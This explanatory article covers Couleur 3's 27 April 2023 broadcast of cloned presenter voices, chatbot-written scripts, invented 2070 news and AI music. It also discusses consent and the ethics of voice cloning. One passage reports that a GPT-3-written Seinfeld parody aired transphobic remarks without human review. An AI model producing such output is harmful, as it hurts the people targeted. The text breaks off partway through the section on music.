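# Couleur 3's day of cloned AI voices: how the Swiss radio experiment was made and what it showed

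## What Couleur 3 broadcast on 27 April 2023

Couleur 3 is a Swiss public radio station for music and comedy, on air since 1982. It belongs to Radio Télévision Suisse (RTS), the French-language broadcaster within SRG SSR, the Swiss public broadcasting corporation. On Thursday 27 April 2023, from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., the station broadcast material that came largely from generative AI, software that produces new text, sound or images. Listeners heard voice clones, synthetic voices that imitated five of the station's presenters. Chatbots had written what the clones said, and AI had composed, performed or selected the music. The station's managers called the experiment a world first.

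OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public about five months earlier, in November 2022, according to Monnet and Vos's *Le règne de l'IA*, a University of Geneva dossier. RTS already had some experience with AI, mostly in work the audience would not notice. The RTS product manager Jean-Paul Persiali said in *Médiatic* (2025), SSR Suisse Romande's magazine for members of the regional broadcasting association, that the archives department had used AI since 2018 to label old recordings. In 2022 his team began building BakerStreet, an in-house tool that journalists can use to transcribe, translate and summarise material. No account of the Couleur 3 day mentions BakerStreet, and the station seems to have used outside products.

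### From 6 a.m. to 7 p.m.

Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press wrote the fullest report from the time, which the magazine *Fortune* published the morning after the broadcast. The other main account is a 2024 interview with Antoine Multone, the head of Couleur 3. He already held that post in May 2020, when RTSR's *La RTS au temps du coronavirus* featured him.

In the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*, Multone told the journalist Gretel Kahn that the station kept its usual schedule of shows and presenters. The presenters talked differently, however. *A.I. is taking your favorite radio by storm* (Keaten, 2023) reports that the clones also read short news flashes at the top of each hour, with invented items from the year 2070 that nobody was likely to take for real news.

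In the morning, the station played songs with AI-generated singing voices. In the afternoon, the software selected copyrighted music, as a DJ would. Listeners started sending messages soon after 6 a.m., and RTS counted several hundred.

Accounts differ on when listeners learned that the voices were cloned. Keaten reported that the station reminded them every 20 minutes, while Multone said in 2024 that it waited for reactions before telling them at noon.

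The clones went off the air at 7 p.m. The station had planned an on-air discussion of the experiment "by real people", as Keaten put it, for the next day, Friday 28 April. His report, published that Friday, refers to the discussion as still to come, and no later account describes it. RTS returned to the subject on another of its stations, RTS Première. *Artificial intelligence takes to the airwaves*, an entry on Avis d'experts, a website that catalogues academics' appearances on RTS, describes a programme about what the media could learn from the day. The site lists the entry under the programme *Médialogues*, directly below an item of 3 May 2023. The list runs from newest to oldest, so the programme probably went out within a week of the experiment.

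### Why the station did it

Multone said the idea came from an argument among his staff about whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would make better music and comedy than they did. He told the Reuters Institute that because Couleur 3 is not a news station, it decided to find out what the software could and could not do and let the audience hear the result, rather than invite experts to debate the question as a news station might. He said the aim was to start a discussion, first in the newsroom and then with listeners.

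That explanation dates from more than a year after the event, and a manager looking back has reason to make his motives sound better. However, an earlier interview supports him. In July 2023 France Télévisions (2023), the French public television group, announced a trend book on generative AI from its blog Méta-Media. In the book, Multone also told Alexandra Klinnik, who works for the group's media laboratory, that the project had begun in the newsroom some months before the broadcast, and that the team had preferred trying the technology to talking about it for hours.

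Multone's comments to reporters in the week of the broadcast had a different emphasis. He told Keaten that media people who put their heads in the sand like ostriches would not stop AI from coming, and that the station wanted to master the technology so that it could then set limits to its use. The American trade publication Radio Ink quoted similar remarks from RTS, in which Multone said the station wanted to test such changes, understand them and see where its own limits lay. Pascal Crittin, the director of RTS, offered reassurance, saying that AI saves time and helps with research but "in no way replaces the human being".

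These motives are compatible, but they set different standards for the day. Starting a discussion only required getting people to talk, while learning where to set limits required the station to come away with some. Multone reported guidelines on how the station and its parent group would and would not use AI only in the 2024 interview.

Keaten raised the possibility that the day was a first step towards getting rid of presenters. Multone denied it. He said in 2024 that his staff had understood the purpose was not "a new, low-cost radio". The known costs support him, though only for the day itself. In the Méta-Media interview he said that the operation was not at all profitable, had cost far more than an ordinary day of radio and would not be repeated. The station paid a few thousand euros to Respeecher, the company that cloned the voices, and its own staff had more work than usual.

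This is limited evidence about future costs, because most of the expense went into learning the tools and preparing five voices that the station used for only 13 hours. A broadcaster that used its clones every day could spread the same costs over a year.

Multone told Keaten that Couleur 3 could get away with the project because people already knew the station as "provocative".

### Three months of preparation

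Every account puts the preparation at three months, so work on the 27 April broadcast must have begun around the end of January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release.

In the more detailed timetable Multone gave the Reuters Institute, the team spent the first two months learning and testing the tools. It spent the last month making sure everything would work on the day, which meant generating material again and again. The staff had to find out how voice cloning works and get the chatbots to match the station's style, including when presenters speak and for how long. Because Couleur 3 focuses on comedy and music, the clones also had to attempt jokes and say something informed about the songs. The team worried most that the software would put false news on air.

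In 2023, the station's managers had given Keaten a slightly different account, in which the three months went into training the AI to understand the station's needs and pick up its offbeat tone. The word "training" can mislead here, because for the scripts the staff used existing chatbots and shaped the output by describing the presenters to them and correcting the results. A good part of the learning was therefore done by the staff, as in the 2024 timetable.

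About ten people from music programming, the editorial team and the technical side carried out the project, according to the Méta-Media interview. They tested around ten AI products, according to the interview's introduction.

Multone has given two accounts of how willing his team was that are hard to reconcile. In April 2023 he told Keaten that there had been a lot of discussion among the staff about whether to go ahead, and that he would have cancelled the project had he seen that his team "wasn't 100% motivated to try it". In 2024 he told the Reuters Institute that about half of the team had been curious and happy to try, and the other half "a bit scared".

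The two statements can both be true, since people can be scared of something and still want to try it. They may also refer to different moments, because the 2024 answer concerns the first reaction to the proposal and the 2023 one concerns the decision to go on. Still, the 2023 report gives the impression of a united team, which the 2024 interview does not. Multone added in 2024 that everybody was happy and proud afterwards, though this is again a boss's description of his employees.

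The five presenters had more at stake than their colleagues, and Multone is again the only source for their reaction. In the Méta-Media interview, he said the experience was intense for them. He said the accuracy of the clones shook them at first, but they later felt that the voices lacked soul and personality and that some expressions sounded false.

### How far AI "controlled" the airwaves

Keaten summed up what the station told him about the 13 hours as "AI controlled its airwaves". The Reuters Institute used almost the same words in 2024, writing that AI had "completely" taken over. This image of AI in control was part of the show. In one message broadcast that day, the station announced that the presenters' "digital alter egos have taken the reins" and ended by saying that a robot had written the message.

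According to the interviews, the broadcast was much closer to an ordinary production, with software doing the writing and speaking. The interviews also show roughly how the work was divided.

| Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Presenters' voices | Produced speech in five cloned voices | Respeecher and the station prepared the clones |
| Scripts and jokes | Wrote the text | Described each presenter's style, asked for new versions, read the text before broadcast |
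| Hourly news flashes | Invented the items | Gave the instruction to write news for 2070 |
| New music | Composed some tracks entirely and others in part | Sang on some of the tracks, by Multone's 2023 account |
| Afternoon music | Selected the tracks | Had made the recordings |
| Sound design | Helped to generate it | Developed it with the software |
| The day as a whole | No role in any account | Kept the usual shows, put the programme together, decided to broadcast it |

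By Multone's account, the staff of Couleur 3 still decided what went on air and could stop it. He told the Reuters Institute that a human read everything before it was broadcast. In the Méta-Media interview, he himself described AI as being at the controls, but added that it was under the station's supervision. Crittin's remarks in Radio Ink support this account. He cited the teams' three months of work as proof that AI was more than a shortcut.

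Multone spoke only of reading the scripts, not of listening to the finished audio, and a clone can deliver a harmless sentence in an odd or misleading tone. He also did not explain whether all 13 hours were complete before 6 a.m. or whether the staff assembled part of the programme during the day. If the software had any real discretion, it was most likely over the afternoon music, where it chose among existing recordings. It is not known whether anybody approved that selection beforehand.

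AI produced most of what listeners heard that day, but people decided what to ask for and what to keep, so "AI controlled the airwaves" is a poor description.

### The state of the record

Almost everything known about the day comes from the station or its parent company. Keaten spoke to Multone by phone and drew on a statement from Swiss public radio. His article is the closest to an outside description because he also reported what the broadcast sounded like, including the wording of its announcements. Radio Ink relied on RTS for its quotations and its selection of listeners' comments. Méta-Media and the Reuters Institute both interviewed Multone. The Reuters Institute interview also exists as a ten-minute podcast, *AI and the Future of Audio. Episode 2*, which the directory Podcast Addict (2024) dates to 2 August 2024.

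The man who ran the project is the only source for its motives, its timetable and the mood of the staff, and the main source for how well it worked. He admitted that the comedy was not funny and that the day cost too much to repeat, and these admissions deserve more trust than his praise for the team spirit. The sources are also careless about smaller details. According to the headline of the Méta-Media interview, AI ran the station for 24 hours, but the introduction gives the hours as 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., as does every other account.

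No recording of the broadcast or RTS page about the day has turned up. Without a recording, nobody can compare the clones with the presenters or count how often the reminders ran. None of the published accounts names the five presenters or quotes any of them. The only cost figure is the few thousand euros for Respeecher, with no total and no count of the hours that some ten people worked over three months.

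## Cloning the five presenters' voices

Multone told Méta-Media (2023) that Couleur 3 wanted to imitate presenters whom the public knew and liked, rather than create abstract or neutral voices like the ones in public transport. This was harder than creating a pleasant announcer's voice, because regular listeners could compare each clone with the presenter they had heard the day before.

### How software copies a voice

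Cloning systems differ in their details, but most of them go through the same four stages.

Voice cloning begins with recordings of the target speaker, the person the clone will imitate. Engineers pick out passages in which only the target speaks, remove noise and cut the audio into short pieces. A radio presenter usually has years of speech in the archive, although at a music station a good deal of it overlaps with songs. Respeecher, the company Couleur 3 hired, works from archive recordings, according to Méta-Media. No account of the project gives the number of minutes per presenter or mentions new recording sessions.

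A neural network called a speaker encoder then turns the recordings into a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that together describe the voice. No single number stands for pitch or hoarseness. Developers train the encoder on speech from thousands of people until it produces similar numbers for recordings of the same person and dissimilar numbers for recordings of different people. With enough audio, engineers can also adjust the cloning model itself to one person, which tends to give a closer copy.

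In the third stage, an acoustic model generates new speech as sound features, commonly a mel spectrogram. This is a grid that shows how strong the sound is in each of about 80 frequency bands, with a new column roughly every hundredth of a second. The embedding determines whose voice the model produces, and a second input, either text or a recording of somebody else speaking, determines the words.

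Finally, a program called a vocoder converts the grid into audio. Broadcast sound commonly has 48,000 values per second, and the grid leaves out some of the sound wave's detail, so the vocoder must fill in the rest. A poor vocoder makes even a good clone buzz or sound metallic. Some newer systems use compact audio codes instead of the grid and a decoder instead of the vocoder, but the steps follow the same order.

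### Measuring the likeness

Engineers can use embeddings to check the finished clone as well. They run a genuine recording and a cloned one through a speaker encoder and compare the two lists of numbers, usually by cosine similarity. If each list is an arrow in space, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For two lists a and b of n numbers each, the formula is:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

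The result ranges from −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. It is 0 when they are at right angles. The length of the arrows doesn't affect the result.

Suppose that an encoder produces only three numbers per recording. In this invented example, a genuine recording of a presenter gives (2, 1, 2) and her clone gives (2, 2, 1). The top of the fraction is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Each arrow has a length of √9 = 3, so the bottom is 3 × 3 = 9, and the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. The table adds two other recordings for comparison.

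| Compared with the genuine recording (2, 1, 2) | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The same presenter on another day | (3, 1, 2) | 0.98 |
| Her clone | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| A colleague | (1, −2, 2) | 0.44 |

The clone's score of 0.89 means little without the other two figures. Two real recordings of the same person rarely match exactly, because microphones, moods and colds change the sound, so the fair target for the clone here is 0.98 rather than 1. Scores from different encoders are not comparable.

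The measure also largely misses delivery, which matters a great deal on radio. Developers train an encoder to recognise a person whether she is reading the news or telling a joke, so it disregards most of what changes from one sentence to the next. A clone can therefore score well and still pause in the wrong place, and only an experiment with listeners can show whether people notice. No account of the Couleur 3 day gives a similarity score.

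### Two ways to give a clone its lines

The input to the third stage determines how much human work a clone needs. In text-to-speech, staff type a line and the software controls the delivery. According to Respeecher, the system first converts the text into a phonetic form, then generates sound from that form and information about rhythm and intonation.

Mistakes can occur in the first of these steps, before the cloned voice is used. Couleur 3's invented news was set in 2070, which a Swiss French speaker would normally pronounce "deux mille septante" and a Parisian "deux mille soixante-dix". A system that follows usage in France would give a Swiss presenter the wrong number word unless somebody spelled out the right one in the script.

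In speech-to-speech conversion, a performer speaks the line and the software changes the performer's voice into the target's. Respeecher's *Debunking the 4 Most Common Voice Synthesis Myths* says the company's software "allows a person to speak in a different voice" and does not replace a human being. The model has to separate the performance, with its words, pauses and changes of pitch, from the sound of the performer's voice. It then generates the same performance in the target's voice.

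| | Text-to-speech | Speech-to-speech conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for each line | Written text | A performance by a person |
| Pauses and emphasis | The software predicts them | The performer supplies them |
| Laughs and sighs | Difficult to specify in writing | The performer supplies them |
| Accent | Depends mainly on the recordings used in training | Comes largely from the performer |
| Changing a line | Edit the text and generate again | Perform it again |

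Respeecher has argued that text-to-speech offers very limited control over emotion, because script notes cannot easily capture the fine points of acting. It has also pointed to problems with unknown words, abbreviations and languages that have little recorded speech. Respeecher built its business on the other method, so it has an interest in making these criticisms, but one of its customers had the same difficulty with emotion.

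### Respeecher and the Hannah England clone

Respeecher became known for its work in film and television. Multone described it in 2024 as an American-Ukrainian company that usually works for Hollywood, and Keaten, citing the company's website, wrote that most of its team is in Ukraine. Its best-known job is probably the voice of Darth Vader in the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*, which Méta-Media mentioned when it introduced the company. Respeecher has also recreated the voices of the American football coach Vince Lombardi, for the 2021 Super Bowl, and the Puerto Rican sports commentator Manuel Rivera Morales, for the Olympic Games.

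Two months after the Couleur 3 broadcast, Respeecher worked on another radio project, for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters to which SRG SSR belongs. *Pioneering Cloned Voice Radio*, a case study on Respeecher's website, describes the EBU project in more detail than any account of the Couleur 3 project.

From 20 to 25 June 2023, during the European Games in Poland, the EBU's radio coverage included the cloned voice of Hannah England, a former British athlete. The clone delivered summaries between live commentary by experts from European Athletics, the sport's governing body on the continent. The EBU wanted the clone to sound indistinguishable from an ordinary broadcaster.

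The EBU had first tried text-to-speech. Micky Curling, its senior radio sports producer, spoke of "frustration by the lack of emotion conveyed", a serious fault in sports coverage. The team then switched to speech-to-speech conversion, in which an actor performed the summaries and the software changed the actor's voice into England's. Curling said that starting from a human performance let the team build highs and lows into the speech.

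Curling blamed the remaining faults on the actor's voice, not the software. He said the team had discovered how important it was to get the source voice as close as possible to the intended one. A station that converts speech therefore needs a performer who can already imitate the target voice fairly well.

Respeecher wrote the case study to attract customers and reports no listening test to support its claim that most listeners could hardly tell the clone from a real person. Curling's remarks about the source actor are more useful, because they concern a practical difficulty that the company could have left out of a sales text.

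### Did people perform the lines at Couleur 3?

It is not known whether Couleur 3 used text-to-speech or speech-to-speech conversion. Neither the interviews with Multone nor the reports from the time cover this. Respeecher named the experiment as an inspiration for the England project but did not describe its work for the station.

Couleur 3 chose Respeecher, which makes it more likely that the station used speech-to-speech conversion than text-to-speech. The programme notes for Heroku's *The Technical Side of Deep Fakes*, a podcast episode with Respeecher's co-founder and technical head Dmytro Bielievtsov, describe the company as a speech-to-speech platform. The EBU used that method with Respeecher in June 2023. The station's heavy workload would also be consistent with speech-to-speech, although text-to-speech can take many attempts to get right too.

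On the other hand, Multone never mentioned performers. He told the Reuters Institute that he wanted people to know how it felt to hear "radio that is made by a computer", and Radio Ink called the programme "AI-voiced". But descriptions like these are weak evidence, because the England case study calls the summaries "generated entirely by AI", but a few paragraphs later Curling discusses the actor who voiced them.

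The amount of speech would not have ruled out performers. If the clones talked for ten minutes in each of the 13 hours, the team needed 130 minutes of finished speech. The ten minutes is only a guess for a music station, but a few colleagues could have recorded that much in the last month of preparation, even with retakes.

Knowing whether software or people spoke the lines would affect how to judge the day. If the station used text-to-speech, software produced the delivery as well as the words, and the clones' odd manner shows the technology's limits at the time. If colleagues or actors spoke the lines, people performed all day in the presenters' cloned voices, and some of the oddness came from them. The failure of the comedy would then count more heavily against the chatbots' scripts, since a person could control the timing.

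### Familiar voices, unfamiliar delivery

Keaten wrote in April 2023 that the synthetic voices were "indistinguishable from a real person's". Multone told the Reuters Institute in 2024 that the people on air "were not speaking exactly the same way" and that listeners knew something was strange.

Keaten was comparing the clones with any real person, so a clone could sound convincing to him without resembling a particular presenter. Multone was comparing them with the same five presenters on the previous day. He added that the voices themselves were the same, so the difference he heard must have been in the delivery. A speaker encoder would probably also have rated the voices as the same, without detecting the difference in delivery.

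Multone has been inconsistent about whether people can tell a clone from a human. In the week of the broadcast he said, in remarks that Radio Ink published, that it was "not easy to distinguish who is speaking, a human or a robot". In 2024 he told the Reuters Institute that a human can still feel whether the speaker is human, "at least for now". The technology had improved in the meantime, so one would expect the opposite shift. Perhaps he was thinking at first of how the voices sounded, and later of what it was like to listen to them for hours.

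Neither Keaten nor Multone based his judgement on a test, but Multone's remark about delivery is the better guide to how the clones sounded, because he knew the presenters and identified what had changed. The presenters were shocked at the clones' accuracy and then complained about expressions that sounded false, which also fits Multone's description better than Keaten's.

### What a presenter has to agree to

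IRCAM, the Paris institute for research on music and sound, describes the voice, like the face and the body, as "the most intimate thing about us" in *Clones, Filters, and Fakes... Ethics and AI*. A presenter also earns a living with their voice, and a clone lets an employer use that voice while the presenter is at home.

Respeecher tried to prevent misuse by obtaining consent and moderating content, according to Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*. Its greatest difficulty was disclosure, because telling an audience that a voice is synthetic can spoil the effect of a film or a play. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media, had asked the framework's supporters to describe how they apply it.

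Respeecher's *Ethics & Public Policies* requires explicit permission for every voice the company replicates, in an agreement that both sides sign. The company uses clients' data only to train voice models, and it holds customers responsible for how they use the results. In June 2023, Respeecher's Bulakh (2023) added that voice owners must give informed consent and that only trusted clients may use the voices. If the company applied these rules to Couleur 3, signed permissions for the five voices should exist, but nobody has published or mentioned them.

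Permission to make a clone also leaves most practical questions open. A station and a presenter need to settle at least five points, and the record on Couleur 3 covers only some of them.

| Point | What the two sides need to settle | What is known about Couleur 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Whether the presenter can refuse, or withdraw later | Multone described a willing team; no agreement is public |
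| Permitted uses | Which programmes, and who approves the clone's lines | The station used the clones for one broadcast and staff read the scripts first; no written limits are public |
| Duration | When the permission ends, and what happens if the presenter leaves or dies | One day on air; no end date is public |
| Pay | A fee for the recordings, a fee for each use, or only the usual salary | Not known |
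| Deletion | Which files, who deletes them and by when | Multone said the clones had been destroyed, as the station had promised the presenters |

The best-documented point is that the clones were deleted. Multone told Méta-Media this in an interview, so they were gone by July 2023, less than three months after the broadcast. He did not say whether Respeecher had also deleted its copies, or what happened to the recordings it used to build them. A promise of deletion should cover both, since anyone with the recordings can make the clones again.

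Pay and permitted uses were already causing disputes elsewhere. In the month of the Couleur 3 broadcast, Les Voix's *IA : ALERTE VOL DE VOIX* (2023) warned French voice actors about recording sessions that producers presented as research. The association had seen contracts that transferred very broad rights, without payment, for undefined uses. It feared that companies would resell the recordings and train voice software on them, and it offered its members a paragraph to add to their contracts. Thomas's *Les comédiens de doublage menacés par les voix de synthèse* (2023) reported in *Le Monde* that 21 unions and associations from ten countries had published a joint manifesto on 25 May.

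Unlike these actors, the Couleur 3 presenters worked for the station, could talk to the person in charge, and had their voices cloned for a single day's use. But a boss is harder to refuse than a studio offering one job, and a salary can make it unclear whether the employer owes anything extra. Multone said he would have cancelled the project without a fully motivated team. This suggests that refusal was possible, but it does not show that one presenter could have refused while the other four went ahead.

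Permission to clone a voice with no end date can have consequences that are hard to foresee. The German technology site Basic Thinking (2025) reported that after the staff left The Rock – Radio Helgoland, its operator, Thore Laufenberg, built an AI system that presents the programmes in the cloned voices of former presenters. One of them has died, and his relatives gave their consent. A contract that sets an end date and names who decides after a presenter's death would spare the family from working out what the presenter would have wanted.

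With speech-to-speech conversion, the contract must also cover the performer, whose work goes on air too. If colleagues performed the lines at Couleur 3, they also needed to agree to the use of their recordings and accept that listeners might attribute their acting to someone else.

Broadcasters have since put some of this in writing. Radio France's *Voix et audio de synthèse* (2026) requires the broadcaster to obtain consent by contract from anyone whose voice it clones, and to analyse how each use affects employees' work. SRG SSR's current AI rules, SSR (2026), treat voices as personal data and forbid cloning real people except in satire and editorial pieces about AI.

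### Cloning in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, the amount of audio needed to clone a voice varied widely between systems. In an early comparison, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman tried both methods on his own voice, supplying 120 minutes of recordings for Respeecher's speech-to-speech conversion. VALL-E, a text-to-speech system that Microsoft had introduced in January 2023, could imitate a speaker from as little as three seconds of audio, though this does not mean the copy was equally good. Microsoft treated VALL-E as research and had no plans to sell it, so Couleur 3 could not use it.

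By 2026, voice-cloning software had become ordinary radio equipment. Radio France permits synthetic and cloned voices only in narrowly defined cases and never as substitutes for its presenters, but its May 2026 list of audio tools includes one product for such voices in regular use, Odia, and two being tested, ElevenLabs and Transperfect. They appear alongside programs that remove noise from recordings. In 2023, by contrast, Couleur 3 had to start by finding out how cloning worked.

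The choice of languages has also grown. One commercial speech-to-speech service now supports 91 locales, though fewer languages, because a locale is a language as used in a particular country. Swiss French and Canadian French, for example, count separately. Support for a locale does not guarantee a convincing local accent, let alone a dialect, but a station using speech-to-speech conversion can partly solve this by choosing a performer from the right region.

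Live use would change a programme like Couleur 3's more than either of these developments. By July 2026 Respeecher was offering real-time conversion, which lets a performer speak on air in another person's voice. The 2023 clones delivered scripts that staff had read in advance. A performer using live conversion could answer a caller or react to a song with a spontaneity that scripted clones lack. But nobody could check the words beforehand, and the presenter whose voice was used might first hear them on the radio.

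Respeecher's current offer to broadcasters is also based on the assumption that they will keep their clones. Respeecher's *AI Voices for Broadcasting & TV* advertises using an approved voice for trailers, recaps and regional promotions without further studio sessions. Each such use lowers the clone's average cost per use, so the station has less reason to delete it.

Deleting a voice clone protects presenters less than it did in 2023. A good clone then required two hours of clean recordings and a specialist company, so replacing a deleted one was difficult. A promise like Couleur 3's still binds the station, but where a short sample is enough, it cannot stop a stranger from cloning a presenter's voice from a recording of the morning show.

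## Producing the scripts, the news and the music

According to Tanter, in *Station Went AI For A Day*, a trade report he reposted on his blog, ChatGPT and other text generators wrote the scripts for the cloned voices. Nobody has published which version of ChatGPT the station used. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, to paying users on 14 March 2023, about halfway through the three months of preparation, so the staff may have changed tools.

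### Giving a chatbot the station's tone

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its language model scores every possible next token, and the program draws one at random, favouring high scores. The scores depend on all the text so far, including the user's request, so a station can change the style of the answer by changing the request, without altering the model.

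The quickest way to get a model to write like a presenter is to describe the presenter, as Couleur 3's staff did. But a model told only to be "offbeat" may produce little more than puns and exclamation marks. Examples can convey what is hard to describe. If staff paste in transcripts of real links, the short passages a presenter speaks between songs, the model will tend to use similar slang and sentence lengths. In early 2023, the ordinary version of ChatGPT could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, enough for a few dozen short links at most. No account mentions whether Couleur 3 used transcripts.

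Couleur 3's style was difficult to define. In November 2022, SSR Suisse Romande (2022) published a working group's report that described an offbeat tone, street interviews, satirical or zany features, some news and event listings, and programmes that could play in the background for hours. The group also warned against humour that went too far, which it had sometimes noticed in the shows *Saucisse 9* and *Les bras cassés*. The chatbots therefore had to be cheeky enough for the station without taking the humour too far.

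Length is easier to specify. At three words per second, a 20-second link has about 60 words, so staff can ask for that many. Chatbots of that time often missed such targets because they do not reliably count words as they write. On a music station, a link that runs over can overlap the start of the singing, which is probably one reason Multone listed speaking time among the things the team had to teach the software.

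The remaining method is to ask again. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same request produces a different text each time. Developers can control how adventurous the draw is with a setting called temperature, T. If the possible next tokens have scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

In this hypothetical example, the model considers only three words to continue the sentence "The aliens came to Geneva to open a …", and the scores are invented.

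| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| restaurant | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| window | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always outputs the most likely word. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied but also produces more sentences that make no sense.

Multone said the team had to "generate and generate again". By a rough calculation, this could have meant reading nearly 2,000 drafts. If the clones spoke for 130 minutes in all, the guess used above to estimate performers' time, they needed 390 links of 20 seconds each. If one draft in five was good enough, the staff had to read an average of five drafts per link, and about one link in nine would still have no usable version after ten attempts.

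A former head of radio at the EBU found the same problem on a smaller scale. He wrote in the trade magazine RedTech that ChatGPT had suggested interview questions much like his own, which saved him a little time. But when he asked it to write the article, making the text sound like him took longer than writing it himself would have, and he still did not find it entirely natural. He only had to reproduce his own style, whereas Couleur 3 had to reproduce the styles of five people.

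### Reading everything before broadcast

The station feared broadcasting false news, so a human read every text before it aired. This fear was reasonable. A language model's scores reflect how likely a continuation is, not whether it is true, so a model can describe an invented event in the same confident style as a real one. ChatGPT's training data also ended in September 2021, so it had no information about the 19 months before the broadcast unless the staff typed it in.

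One person could read all the scripts in under two hours, since 130 minutes of speech at three words per second comes to 23,400 words. A reader will notice an insult or an invented plane crash, but may miss a wrong album release date because the sentence sounds fine. The clones had to talk knowledgeably about music, so small factual errors were probably the greater risk. Multone did not mention whether anybody checked the scripts against other sources.

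A comedy show from the same winter supports the rule. *RadioGPT creates AI-powered DJs for local broadcasts*, an article mainly about a system that turned trending local topics into radio scripts, also describes an endless parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The parody began on the streaming site Twitch in January 2023. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the dialogue, and other software produced the voices and the animation. In February Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days because the main character's stand-up routine had included transphobic remarks that a person reading the script in advance could have stopped.

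Some later experiments gave AI far more freedom. Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* reported that Andon Labs, an AI safety and research group, had AI models both host and produce radio shows, which meant finding content as well as filling the airtime. At Couleur 3, people remained the producers. Multone said in 2024 that the station still had a human check everything AI made, although by then it used AI mainly for jobs such as transcription and tagging.

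News produced with AI still needs checking, even though the models have improved. The EBU and the BBC studied what happens when people get their news from assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* summed up whether the assistants can be trusted as "not yet". The assistants in the study answered questions directly, without an editor, so it shows what errors a station would have to catch rather than what would reach its listeners.

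### Good texts, weak jokes

In 2024 Multone told the Reuters Institute that the texts were "good, but not funny", and that humans were still better at the creative part. But in 2023 Keaten had called the jokes and laughter "contagious". One listener, whose message Radio Ink published, found the jokes flat.

Multone was a biased judge. In the week of the broadcast he said that humour and surprise remained human characteristics, and that the team had never doubted this. He had expected the comedy to fail, and a failure suited a manager whose staff were worried about their jobs. But he was criticising his own programme, and he knew how funny it usually was. Keaten's remark is weaker evidence because it comes from the lively opening of a news report.

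The way language models choose words helps to explain the result. A good punchline is unexpected but makes sense immediately. In the example above, "bank" is a joke anyone might make about Geneva, and a low temperature produces it repeatedly. A high temperature produces "window" more often, but that word is merely odd. No temperature setting picks out words that are both unexpected and fitting, so someone with a sense of humour has to go through the drafts.

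The comedy Couleur 3 wanted also did not suit ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the chatbot to avoid giving offence, while the station's humour sometimes went too far even for a friendly working group. Radio jokes often depend on something that happened that morning, but the scripts had to be ready early enough to be checked before broadcast. The chatbots were not the only problem, because the clones' odd delivery could spoil even a good line.

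Broadcasters have continued to report problems with delivery. After the Flemish station TOPradio tried an AI presenter, its manager, Vanden Berghe, told RedTech that timing, spontaneity and personality were still hard to reproduce. He said small differences in pronunciation also became noticeable in longer passages, and he thought the technology was better suited to commercials. This is one manager's impression, and like Multone he runs a station that employs human presenters, but the two men agree on what the AI presenters lacked.

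### News from the year 2070

The best comic material on record from the day is the news. Keaten described three items from the hourly flashes:

- Geneva had temporarily banned spaceships from its airspace after complaints about noise.
- The first underwater restaurant in Lake Zurich had opened.
- Extraterrestrial tourists had mistaken swans on a Swiss lake for inflatable toys.

The joke about spaceships works because it treats them as the subject of an ordinary Swiss noise dispute. The staff had already set up that contrast by asking the software to write news for 2070, so it only had to fill in the details, which is easier than inventing a joke from nothing.

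The instruction also helped keep listeners from confusing the flashes with the day's real news. The usual safeguard, an announcement that the content is artificial, works only for people who hear it. If a reminder ran every 20 minutes, someone who listened for five minutes at a random time had roughly a one-in-four chance of hearing it. Multone later said there was no announcement before noon. If so, a listener who heard only the 8 a.m. flash could tell that it wasn't real news only from its content, which had spaceships over Geneva.

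Setting the news in the future also avoided the chatbots' problem with facts, because the items did not report real events. This made the flashes easy to check, since the reader only had to make sure that each item was absurd enough and insulted nobody.

The restaurant story was less obviously invented. Norway has had an underwater restaurant since 2019, and a half-attentive listener could believe that Zurich was getting one. Listeners needed the date and the stranger stories around it to recognise it as fiction, so a clip of it alone could have misled people.

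Only the news flashes were so absurd that listeners were unlikely to believe them. A false claim about a living musician, spoken by a familiar presenter's clone between two songs, would have sounded as believable as on any other day. For the rest of the programme, the station relied on its readers to catch such claims. Crittin, the RTS director, nevertheless told Radio Ink that RTS wanted to offer the public "a reliable shield against fake news".

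### Did real news go out as well?

Tanter wrote that the only content not made by AI was "any news bulletins". If he meant the 2070 flashes, he was wrong, since AI wrote them and synthetic voices read them. His sentence makes sense if RTS journalists also read real bulletins that day. He cited the technology site ZDNet for RTS's view of the experiment but gave no source for the remark about the bulletins.

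Some evidence suggests that Couleur 3 aired both real news and the futuristic flashes. The working group listed news among the station's normal content in 2022, and Multone said that the station kept all its usual shows. The station would also have had more reason to avoid confusion with real news if the two ran close together. But Keaten reported that the futuristic flashes aired at the top of the hour, when real bulletins usually air, and did not mention any other news. Multone also recalled telling listeners at noon that AI had generated every text.

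The word "any" also leaves it unclear whether listeners heard real bulletins between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m. Tanter's source may have been passing on a rule that AI must not write real news, rather than describing the schedule.

### Four uses of AI in the music

AI did four different jobs in the day's music, and these differed in how much of the work it took over from musicians. Reports about the day often put all the music under one label.

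Multone told Keaten that AI composed some of the songs from beginning to end. In such a song, software produces the melody, harmony and arrangement, but people still write the request and decide which result to play.

Other songs were only partly AI-generated, which could mean anything from a musician singing over a generated backing track to one borrowing a single drum pattern. Nobody has published a list of these songs or explained which parts were AI-generated.

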